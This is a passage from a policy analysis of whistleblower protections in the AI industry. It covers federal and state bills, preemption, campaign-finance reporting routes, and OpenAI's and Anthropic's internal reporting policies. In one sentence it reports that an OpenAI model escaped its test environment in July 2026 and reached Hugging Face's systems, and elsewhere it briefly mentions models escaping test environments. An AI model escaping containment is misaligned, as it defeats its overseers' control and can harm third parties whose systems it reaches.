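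The president would also have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber overrode his veto. Donald Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He might still sign a law against retaliation, since it would impose far less on companies than licensing or mandatory testing would.

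### Whether a federal law would displace the state ones

Grassley's bill has no clause overriding state law (a preemption clause), so an employee in New York could keep using her state's broader law and would also gain a federal claim.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is more of a threat to state protections. It would set national safety rules for companies that train the largest models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office expects these rules to replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft whose whistleblower protections Sayidali and colleagues rank below Grassley's.

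As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the bill preserves state laws of general application. New York's section 740, California's section 1102.5 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act should survive, since they cover employers in every industry.

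The whistleblower sections of SB 53 are less secure because they apply only to frontier developers. A court might well leave the ban on retaliation in place, since retaliation is not one of the three areas. A company would have a better argument against the anonymous reporting channel, which it could describe as a form of incident reporting.

Preemption could also weaken a general whistleblower law without changing its wording. Section 1102.5 protects an employee of a large California developer who reports that the company has ignored its safety framework, because the section covers reports of illegal conduct and SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework. If federal law displaced that duty without replacing it, the report would no longer concern a breach of the law. Section 1102.5 would still protect the employee if Congress created an equivalent federal duty, because it also covers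 breaches of federal law.

Trahan has since moved towards protecting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November would turn the clause into a "floor", so that more protective state laws would stand. She has not released the full text, and according to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Under a floor, somebody would still have to decide which laws are more protective. SB 53's reporting channel offers anonymity that Grassley's bill does not, but the bill covers far more people.

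In July 2025, Anthropic suggested a narrower approach in a proposal for transparency legislation. The proposal would make it illegal for a developer to lie about following its own safety framework, so that existing whistleblower laws would apply to reports of such lies. This would help an employee who knows that her company invented a test result, but would do little for one who thinks that the company followed its framework honestly and that the framework missed a deadly risk.

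### Paying people who report illegal chip exports

Grassley's bill offers no reward, but the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people who report breaches of American export controls on AI chips, such as smuggling chips to China. They would receive between 10% and 30% of any fines the government collects as a result.

Smuggling cases suit this approach because investigators often need someone who knows where the chips went. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, on suspicion of smuggling. An employee who had seen the servers leave could have quickly told them a great deal.

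Giving whistleblowers a share of fines works much less well for the dangers that worry safety researchers. If a dangerous model breaks no law, there is no fine to share. The False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery, has a similar limit. It might reward an employee who proved that her company had lied about safety tests to win a federal contract, but not one who reported equally poor testing of a product sold only to the public.

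### The case for protecting reports of lawful dangers

Supporters of Grassley's bill argue that the most serious AI risks often come from legal conduct. The 22 groups wrote that insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal" and given policymakers the evidence they needed to act. A law that protects only reports of crimes and regulatory breaches gives whistleblowers the least protection in a new industry, where legislators have not yet written most of the rules.

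In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected her. They slightly overstate the gap by naming New York as the only state that protects more than reports of legal violations, since Illinois now also protects reports of dangers. Her protection would still have depended on where she worked, and in California she would have had to qualify under SB 53's narrow rules.

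Secrecy agreements are the supporters' other main concern. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) says that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI staff from going to the federal government. Securities rules already bar companies from using such agreements to block reports of securities violations, but the bill would help people whose concerns are unrelated to investors.

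### Objections and replies

The bill's opponents have been much less visible than its supporters. The main objections are familiar from disputes over other whistleblower laws and AI bills, and some have merit in this case.

A company could complain that the standards are too vague for it to know in advance what counts as a "substantial and specific danger" or an appropriate response to one. Senator Rand Paul made a related argument in September 2026 when he blocked a separate bill to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. Grassley's bill also defines AI very broadly.

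Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a federal appeals court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. Under that approach, an engineer who can show how a model could escape a particular test environment has a much stronger claim than one who fears that AI will escape human control some day. So the phrase is less vague than it looks, but it may exclude some of the long-term risks that AI researchers take most seriously.

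The words "appropriately respond" are harder to defend, because the bill does not define them. If a safety team asks for a three-month delay and the company instead adds a filter and releases the model on time, experts could disagree about whether that response was appropriate. The worker needs only a reasonable belief that it was inappropriate, so a court would not have to settle the technical question. A company could therefore lose a lawsuit after making a defensible decision, but only if it had also punished someone for questioning that decision.

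A useful safety report may have to reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models. California's legislature put a trade-secret exception in section 1102.5 to address this concern. Grassley's bill has no such exception, but it protects only a "lawful act", and a company could argue that revealing its secrets was unlawful.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only when they are reporting a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a lawful danger may not be covered, even though protecting such reports is the main purpose of the proposed AI whistleblower law. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to confidential reports made under the new law.

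One objection is that a detailed report of a security hole could help a thief if it leaked. The bill reduces this risk by not covering disclosures to the press or the general public, and security holes are also a risk when employees are afraid to report them. However, an employee could send the details to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the bill does not require a secure channel. Requiring the most sensitive reports to go to a few offices equipped to handle them would address much of this objection, but employees would have fewer alternatives if those offices ignored them.

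The bill would partly duplicate existing law. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* lists many whistleblower laws that Congress has already passed, and an AI employee who tells the SEC that her company has deceived investors is protected today. But private-sector protections are generally tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, and many AI dangers fit none of them. The overlap also adds very little burden for an honest employer, which can comply with several bans on retaliation by not retaliating.

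### Where the companies stand

Companies usually take positions on whole bills, so it is hard to tell what they think of the whistleblower provisions, even from their lobbying reports.

None of the 22 groups that signed the 2025 letter is an AI developer. But Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025 and listed the whistleblower protections among the bill's main requirements. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that also protected whistleblowers, but its stated reason was that the federal government should regulate frontier models. That reason doesn't show that OpenAI objected to the whistleblower terms, and it wouldn't apply to a federal law such as Grassley's.

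The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national set of AI rules. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no help in working out what a ban on retaliation would cost.

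A 2026 Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. The White House wrote in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The passages Broadband Breakfast quotes from the letter do not mention the right to sue.

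## When the report is about political conduct

An employee who reports troubling political spending by her company usually has less legal protection than one who reports a safety breach. Most political spending is lawful, and most whistleblower laws protect reports of violations. Even in New York and Illinois, where the law also covers serious public dangers, a court would be unlikely to treat a donation as one. California's SB 53 and Senator Grassley's federal bill would rarely help either, because they deal with AI itself and not with AI companies' political spending.

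Suppose an accountant at an AI company in San Francisco can see its payments and some of its executives' emails. What she could safely report depends on who made a payment, what it was for, and sometimes the day it was made.

### An executive gives his own money

She learns that the chief executive has given $1 million of his own money to a super PAC. Such gifts are common on both sides of the argument over AI regulation. According to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave that amount to a group that favours regulation. Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman among the donors to Leading the Future.

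The donation is legal, so the accountant has no violation to report, and the super PAC has to disclose the donation anyway. She might also know that he wanted to defeat the sponsor of an AI safety bill, but that motive is legal too. If she sent his emails to a newspaper, the company could fire her for breaching confidentiality, and section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, would not protect her.

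Her position changes if the company secretly pays the executive a $1 million bonus to cover the gift. The company is then the real donor, and hiding that is illegal. Section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause, so it should still protect her if she reports the bonus to an agency and the bonus turns out to be for something else. It would not protect her if she knew the gift was lawful but thought it should be illegal.

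### The company reimburses staff for donations

Suppose the company asks ten engineers to give $3,000 each to a Senate candidate and repays them through their bonuses. Companies may not give to federal candidates, and the federal statute in FindLaw's *§ 30122. Contributions in name of another prohibited* also forbids anyone to contribute in another person's name. The FEC's *Contributions in the Name of Another are Strictly Prohibited* (2014) warns companies against bonuses that come with instructions to donate.

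The penalties are large compared with the sums involved. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 30109. Enforcement*, a company that knowingly and wilfully channelled $30,000 through its staff would face a civil penalty of between $90,000 and $300,000. Because the total exceeds $25,000, the people responsible could also go to prison for up to five years.

The accountant could report this to the FEC, the Justice Department or her manager, and section 1102.5 would protect her. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, so an engineer who declined to join the scheme would have a claim if the company punished him for refusing.

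An engineer who accepted the money is in a worse position, because the ban also covers anyone who knowingly lets another person use their name. He may be confessing to an offence if he reports the scheme. The FEC generally offers people who report their own violations a penalty 25% to 75% lower than they would otherwise pay, but he should speak to a lawyer before he writes to anyone.

### A federal contractor gives to a super PAC

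A company may normally give any amount to a super PAC, but a federal contractor may not give anything. The FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* (2024) explains that the ban begins when negotiations start or the agency requests proposals, whichever comes first. It ends when the company finishes the work or the negotiations end, whichever is later. If the accountant's company gave $500,000 during that period, it could owe a penalty of up to $500,000, or up to $1 million if it broke the law knowingly and wilfully. She could report the gift to the same places as the reimbursements, with the same protection.

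Outsiders can catch some of these violations by comparing donation records with contract records. In *Government Contractors Are Making Political Contributions, Despite Longstanding Ban*, Shaw (2019) found at least seven companies with active federal contracts that had given to political committees in the 2018 election cycle. But contract databases list awards, so an outsider would have trouble finding out when contract negotiations began, which someone who worked on the bid would know.

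The ban does not cover state or local elections, or donations that executives make from their own money. It applies only to companies that contract directly with the federal government, so it may not cover an AI company whose model reaches agencies only through a reseller.

Gifts to a 501(c)(4) organisation are harder to judge. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors* raised the issue of such gifts in relation to Anthropic, which had won a defence contract worth up to $200 million and whose executives were expected to support a network funded through a 501(c)(4). But the ban on contributions by federal contractors, in the U.S. Code's *§ 30119. Contributions by Government contractors*, covers contributions "to any person for any political purpose or use". A gift that a company earmarks for advertisements against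 a Senate candidate looks much more like a breach than general support for an organisation that also publishes policy research. The company's instructions for the money could settle the matter, and an employee may be the only person willing to reveal them.

### Taking a complaint to the FEC

An employee, like anyone else, may complain to the FEC, but not anonymously. She must give her full name and address and swear to the complaint before a notary, and she can be prosecuted if she lies. The law forbids the FEC to investigate solely on the basis of a complaint from someone who hides their identity from the agency. Within five days of receiving a proper complaint, the FEC sends a copy to everyone she accuses, who then have 15 days to reply. If she accuses her employer, it could therefore learn of her report, and probably of her part in it, within a week.

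She could instead pass her evidence to a campaign-finance group and let it file in its own name. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter enforcement, alleged that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network had hidden their spending behind shell companies. Its summary, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), gives only the accuser's side. An employee with the invoices could greatly strengthen or weaken such a complaint. However, section 1102.5 does not cover reports to a private group. The FEC also asks complainants to identify the source of anything they don't know first-hand, so the group might have to choose between naming her and filing a weaker complaint.

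Federal campaign-finance law does not protect her from retaliation for reporting, because the Federal Election Campaign Act has no anti-retaliation clause. She has to rely on state law, or on a federal criminal statute (section 1513(e) of title 18) that makes it a crime to harm someone's livelihood in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. That statute could cover a report to the FBI about reimbursed donations, but only prosecutors can use it, and a prosecution would not get her job back.

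The FEC cannot currently investigate even a well-documented complaint, because it needs four of its six commissioners to hold a vote and has had fewer than four since the end of April 2025. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), quoting the New York Times on 2 December, put the gap at 19 months, the longest in half a century. Staff still publish donation reports and accept complaints, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), but nobody can open an investigation or approve a fine. The backlog of enforcement cases grew from 154 to 307 in a year. UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months* reports that 95 of these are approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties in court, so many may expire before anyone examines them.

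The two remaining commissioners are Democrats. President Trump nominated two Republicans in February 2026, but by early October the Senate had not held a hearing for either. If it confirmed both, the FEC would have four members, and a single dissent could block any enforcement action.

Two other routes remain open. The Justice Department can still prosecute campaign-finance crimes without an FEC quorum (Garrett, 2025, Congressional Research Service). This route works best for knowing and wilful violations, such as the reimbursement scheme. An employee might hesitate to use it if the donor were an ally or an opponent of the president, who appoints the department's leaders.

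She could also sue the FEC if it has not acted within 120 days of her complaint. A court can order the agency to act within 30 days, and if it doesn't, she may sue the violator herself. Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC, sued over such a delay in 2026, and the FEC responded with its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). A large committee can afford such a suit much more easily than an accountant who has just lost her job. She would also have to show that the violation injured her. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court accepted that voters are injured when they cannot get information that the law requires a group to publish, so a hidden donor would give her a better case than a contractor's openly reported gift.

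### The company secretly funds an "independent" group

Now the accountant finds that her company has paid $3 million to a nonprofit that campaigns against an AI bill and describes itself as a voice for small businesses. Many people would want to know this before reading the group's next letter to Congress. But the payment is probably legal, since the nonprofit can usually keep its donors private and no general federal law bars it from exaggerating its independence in a policy debate.

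Undisclosed funding of an advocacy group could become illegal if the company providing it also helps to run the group's lobbying. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an organisation that lobbies Congress must name any other organisation that gives more than $5,000 towards that lobbying in a quarter and actively takes part in planning, supervising or controlling it. The group should normally list a company whose staff choose which senators the group will visit and draft what it will tell them, but it need not list one that only sends money. Advertisements that urge the public to call their senators do not count as lobbying under the Act. If the group urges people to vote for or against a federal candidate, separate campaign-finance rules can require it to name donors who gave for that purpose.

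Reports of Lobbying Disclosure Act violations go to the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who can demand a correction and refer the case to the federal prosecutor in Washington. The maximum civil fine is $200,000. The Act has no protection against retaliation, so the accountant would again depend on section 1102.5. A California appeals court held in *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013) that the section can protect employees who report other people's violations, which matters here because the group, not her employer, filed the misleading report. The Secretary and the Clerk may not count as a government agency, so she might be safer writing to the prosecutor.

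If she has only the payment record, she may not know whether the company controlled the group's lobbying. Without evidence of that control, she could struggle to show reasonable cause, so Section 1102.5 would protect her least in this situation.

Groups that favour AI regulation also keep donors private. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules, had more than $50 million in April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, had given $20 million, so at least $30 million came from donors the public could not identify. This is lawful, and an employee who leaked the other donors' names to a reporter would be as exposed as the accountant.

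### Managers press staff to support a candidate or bill

California gives employees unusually strong protection against political pressure. Section 1101 of the Labor Code forbids employers from adopting rules that control their employees' political activities, and section 1102 forbids them from threatening to fire employees to make them follow or avoid a political course. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the state's Supreme Court held that political activity includes promoting a cause as well as supporting a candidate. A manager who threatens to fire engineers unless they sign a letter against an AI bill is therefore breaking the law.

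He may still tell them that the bill would hurt the company and invite them to sign. An engineer up for promotion may feel that she can't refuse, but without a threat or a rule, she will find it hard to prove a violation. California passed a law in 2024 to protect employees who refuse to attend political meetings at work, but a federal judge blocked it in September 2025.

An employee whose manager threatens her can sue or complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. Section 1102.5 protects the complaint because it concerns a breach of state law. Under federal campaign-finance law, a company's own political committee may not use money that managers obtained by threatening people's jobs, and anyone who asks an employee to give to the committee must tell her that she can refuse without reprisal. This right to refuse is the closest that law comes to a ban on retaliation, but it does not protect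 people who report someone else's donation.

New York law protects off-duty campaigning for candidates and fund-raising for parties and advocacy groups. It may not cover an engineer who testifies for an AI bill on her day off, but California's broader wording probably does.

### Objecting to the company's politics

An employee who signs an open letter against her company's campaign to weaken an AI bill is dissenting. Unlike an employee who tells the FEC about reimbursed donations, she usually has no violation to report, so whistleblower laws do little for her. Other laws may help.

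Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this can include political appeals, such as a newsletter criticising a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The issue has to affect the workers as employees. If AI engineers jointly opposed their company's lobbying to override state whistleblower laws, they would have a good argument that Section 7 protects them, because those laws affect their jobs. Their argument would be weaker if they objected that the lobbying endangered the public.

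Section 7 generally does not protect an engineer who objects alone and only for herself. The Act also excludes independent contractors and supervisors, and it defines a supervisor broadly enough to include someone who uses her own judgement to assign work to others. That could rule out many team leaders, who often have the best view of what the company is doing. Employees can also lose protection if they attack the company's product without linking the attack to a labour dispute. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had done this by handing out leaflets that called their station's programmes second-rate. AI staff who publicly call a model dangerous while criticising their company's lobbying run a similar risk.

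California's sections 1101 and 1102 protect individuals too, and they don't require the issue to affect working conditions. But the employee has to show that the company punished her for her politics. If she quoted an internal strategy memo in her open letter, the company can say that it dismissed her for the leak. A lobbyist who refuses to argue for the company's position would have a much harder case than an engineer who criticises it at a weekend rally, because arguing for it is the lobbyist's job.

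### Whether the law should protect more

The case for wider protection is that the present rules leave out so much political influence. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors before the 2026 midterm elections, and argues that such money shapes who can run for office and what they do once elected. Most of it is presumably lawful, so an employee who knows what a donor wanted in return can't safely say so unless it reveals a crime. Even people who have seen a violation may keep quiet because they can't tell whether a contract had started or who was directing a group's lobbying.

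The strongest objection is that people have a right to join and fund causes in private. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil-rights organisation to hand over its membership list, which would have exposed members to violence and job loss. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down California's demand that charities name their largest donors to the state. A whistleblower law would not order anyone to publish a list, but if it protected leaks of lawful donations, one hostile employee could expose every donor to a group, including small donors with good reason to fear harassment.

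Employers also have a reasonable interest in planning lawful advocacy in confidence. A company deciding whether to oppose a bill needs its staff to argue frankly about the weaknesses of the bill and of the company itself. If any participant could safely pass the discussion to the other side, the company would probably include fewer people and write less down. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), when it shielded some of a California ballot campaign's internal messages from its opponents in a lawsuit. The same reasoning would protect a safety organisation planning how to get the bill passed.

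These objections are persuasive against protecting every disclosure of lawful political activity, but they have little force against protecting reports of violations, since nobody has a right to reimburse donors in secret. Congress could add a ban on retaliation to the Federal Election Campaign Act and let employees complain without revealing their names to the accused. It could also protect confidential reports to an official when a company lies to a legislature about whether it funds a group. This would cover the worst cases of hidden funding without exposing ordinary donors. For now, such reports would have to go to the Justice Department or a state agency, because the FEC could not vote to investigate them.

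## What the companies' own reporting policies promise

An AI company can promise its staff more protection than the law gives them, for example by promising not to punish anyone for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Many AI staff in California can't otherwise report such dangers safely. OpenAI has made roughly that promise in a published policy, and Anthropic has published a narrower policy. These policies help less with political spending. An accountant at OpenAI could report that managers were reimbursing staff for donations, because that is illegal, but a lawful secret gift to an advocacy group would probably fall outside the policy.

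### OpenAI's policy grows from 3 pages to 13

OpenAI published its first Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy banned retaliation, covered contractors and offered an anonymous reporting line. But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that it gave little detail on how OpenAI would protect people, and that reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, adds that whistleblowers weren't assured of a reply and couldn't tell which reports would lead to an investigation.

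In January OpenAI (2026) replaced this with a 13-page policy that gives its compliance team the central role. The team runs the anonymous line, tracks each concern and brings in experts. The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. They need only a reasonable belief that something is wrong, so they stay protected if they make an honest mistake.

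Staff may also go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The policy's examples include Congress, which SB 53 may not cover, and the California Attorney General. But the policy lists media leaks as misconduct, and only its appendix for the European Union describes circumstances in which the law may protect public disclosure. In a statement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) said its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

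### What happens to a safety report

OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns through separate procedures. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator discusses the findings with departments such as human resources and agrees the outcome with a manager. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. If the case involved retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may contact that person again 30 to 45 days after closing it.

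When an employee raises an AI safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team and relevant experts consider whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. They may conclude that the company has already made the decision properly, or take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review ends, but its two-day and 30-day targets apply only to misconduct reports. AIWI lists the new timelines among the policy's main improvements without mentioning this limit.

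There is a reasonable case for treating the two kinds of report differently. Suppose a researcher thinks a filter against weapons advice is too weak, and the executives who approved it disagree. An investigator would have no wrongdoer to identify. A review could at least establish that the executives had seen her test results, although she might still be just as worried.

A review makes much less sense if a manager secretly skipped a test that OpenAI's safety framework requires, because somebody then needs to find out what he did. The policy lists noncompliance with the framework as an AI safety concern, but it also lists breaches of AI law and intentional breaches of the company's AI safety policies as misconduct. Since SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, an engineer who saw the manager skip the test would have a good argument for a full investigation. She would be wise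 to mention the law in the first line of her report.

### What the new policy still leaves out

AIWI found that OpenAI had fully or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI had developed the recommendations by comparing OpenAI's 2024 policy with the EU's Whistleblower Directive and Transparency International's principles for internal reporting systems. Lawyers and scholars contributed, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the group that developed the international standard on the subject.

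The figure of 8 is encouraging, but it combines complete and partial fixes. AIWI assessed only the document, without evidence of how OpenAI handles actual reports, and called the result preliminary. Outside pressure may not have caused the changes, since OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations.

An employee who disagrees with the outcome still has no right of appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee. AIWI could not tell how independent the compliance team is from the legal department and the executives. OpenAI also does not commit to reporting, even to its board, how many people use the system or what happens to them. Its promise not to reveal a whistleblower's identity without her consent, except where the law requires it, appears only in the EU appendix.

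The policy also omits several of SB 53's requirements, such as monthly updates on an investigation. OpenAI has to meet them anyway, so an employee who reads only the policy may underestimate her rights. AIWI is encouraged that anyone at the company may use the anonymous line, which it takes as a sign that OpenAI regards all its employees as "covered employees" under SB 53. That seems optimistic, because a company can let its accountants use a hotline without conceding in court that they are responsible for managing critical safety risks.

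The ban on retaliation has a gap too. It covers subtle punishments, such as isolating someone from her colleagues, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". If an engineer received her first bad review a month after making a report, the company could call it honest feedback.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's policy, published in December 2025, covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic deals with breaches of law and other misconduct in separate, unpublished policies.

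Anthropic employees can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX, an outside company. Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about him go instead to the company's president, who was then Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei. An employee who wanted to accuse the chief executive might well hesitate to report to either of them.

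The policy's narrow subject is a limitation because Anthropic has two safety frameworks. Anthropic says on its transparency page that it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and that the RSP remains voluntary. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, but the page does not list them among the risks for which the RSP sets thresholds. An employee who reported that the company had skipped a cyberattack test required by the compliance framework would be reporting a breach of California law, and section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, should protect her. But the published reporting policy might not cover her report, and outsiders cannot read the policy that presumably would.

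By contrast, the reporting policy clearly covers an employee who reports a breach of the RSP, but the law may not. Anthropic states in the policy that the law protects such reports from retaliation. AIWI wanted to know the legal basis for this, which is a good question because a company that breaks a voluntary policy has not necessarily broken any law.

Anthropic can also change what counts as a breach by rewriting its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, urges the company in its report card on AI companies, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), to reverse version 3.0's retreat from its commitments to pause. If Anthropic continued work that the earlier version would have stopped, an employee could have reported a breach in January 2026, but perhaps not in March.

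The policy's most promising feature is a commitment to check that the company follows it, through continuous monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI believes no other frontier company had publicly made such a commitment. Anthropic has not promised to publish the results, though it once informally shared some information about how its reporting system was used, in a review with the testing organisation METR. It revised the policy in February 2026, adding more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might breach the RSP. The informal option should help an employee who is unsure what she has seen and doesn't want to accuse a colleague.

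### The campaign to publish, and the companies that have not

In July 2025 AIWI launched the Publish Your Policies campaign, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees. The campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, distinguishes three levels of openness. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company. AIWI wants every company to reach at least Level 1.

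By early June 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not done so, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google's code of conduct describes some reporting channels and bans retaliation. Meta's code refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that is not publicly available. Meta told the Institute that it was also developing a procedure for sending reports of AI risks to its Chief AI Officer and others. xAI has said that its employees are protected when they warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. In a 2025 survey, it also told the Institute that it has a private policy and that its compliance or legal department oversees reports. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel for users.

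AIWI argues that a company has little to lose by publishing its reporting policy, since the policy contains no trade secrets. Companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken already publish theirs, and a study of 70 Dutch firms found that 54% published statistics on their cases.

Publication would also let employees read the rules without anyone noticing. One insider told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable to ask about the procedures. A former insider said managers automatically found out when someone took training on internal reporting. AIWI reports that a large share of the insiders it interviewed did not know or understand their company's system. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation may be unusually distrustful of their employers, so the problem could be less common among employees in general.

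The companies have offered little public argument against publishing their reporting policies. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about it. Another company, which AIWI's founder would not name, sent the campaign a cease-and-desist letter.

### How Google scored highest without a public policy

The Future of Life Institute rates reporting policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. The items include whether a policy protects former employees and whether investigators understand AI. Seven outside experts separately grade each company's governance, taking into account its legal structure and how it has treated people who spoke up.

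| Company | Policy public by June 2026 | Policy score, November 2025 | Policy score, 2026 | Governance grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For RSP breaches only | 4.7 | 5.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | No | 4.9 | 5.6 | C- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 | C |
| Meta | No | 2.2 | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | F |
| Mistral | No | Not rated | 0.5 | F |

Google came first in November 2025 because the Future of Life Institute counted companies' survey answers as well as their published documents. Google received only 2 points for making its policy accessible, and the institute recorded that Google DeepMind had no public policy. But Google ticked boxes in the survey to confirm that it protected contractors and suppliers, accepted reports made in good faith and allowed anonymous reporting, and it received full marks on several such items.

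Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, cited Google's transparency about its policy as an example of progress. The Institute publishes the survey answers, so outsiders can see how Google describes its policy, but they cannot check that description against the policy itself.

This method penalises silence by scoring an item 0 when there is no information. Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not answer the 2025 survey. It answered the next one, and its score more than doubled. Some of that gain comes from protections that may not yet work in practice. Meta got full marks for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework, although it told the Future of Life Institute that it was still developing the procedure for those reports.

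Small differences between the scores mean little. Google's score rose from 4.9 to 5.6 although the company told the Institute that nothing had changed since the previous year. The Institute raised Google's mark for confidentiality from 2 to 8 and cut its mark for anonymous two-way reporting from 10 to 0.

OpenAI also got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting in 2026, which looks like a mistake. Its policy promises that the compliance team can communicate through the reporting line with people who remain anonymous. Its 0 for protecting reports to regulators and outside AI safety bodies is doubtful too, because the policy protects people who tell the California Attorney General about potentially catastrophic safety problems. The overall score is the average of five category averages, so full marks on these two items would raise OpenAI from 5.4 to about 6.1 and put it first.

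The items on which every company scored 0 are more informative than the ranking. In both editions, no company earned a point for measuring how well its reporting system works, or for monitoring retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. OpenAI's check after 30 to 45 days would miss retaliation that a manager delayed until the next annual review.

### Why a written promise may not bind the company

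Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. A promise not to retaliate could limit this power if it became part of the employment contract. But AIWI notes that American technology companies' contracts usually contain disclaimers that preserve the employer's full discretion, so employees may be unable to enforce the promise.

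In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), California's Supreme Court accepted that a company's policies and conduct can create an implied promise to dismiss people only for good cause. But in *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the court noted that such claims had usually failed when the employee had signed a written agreement allowing dismissal at will.

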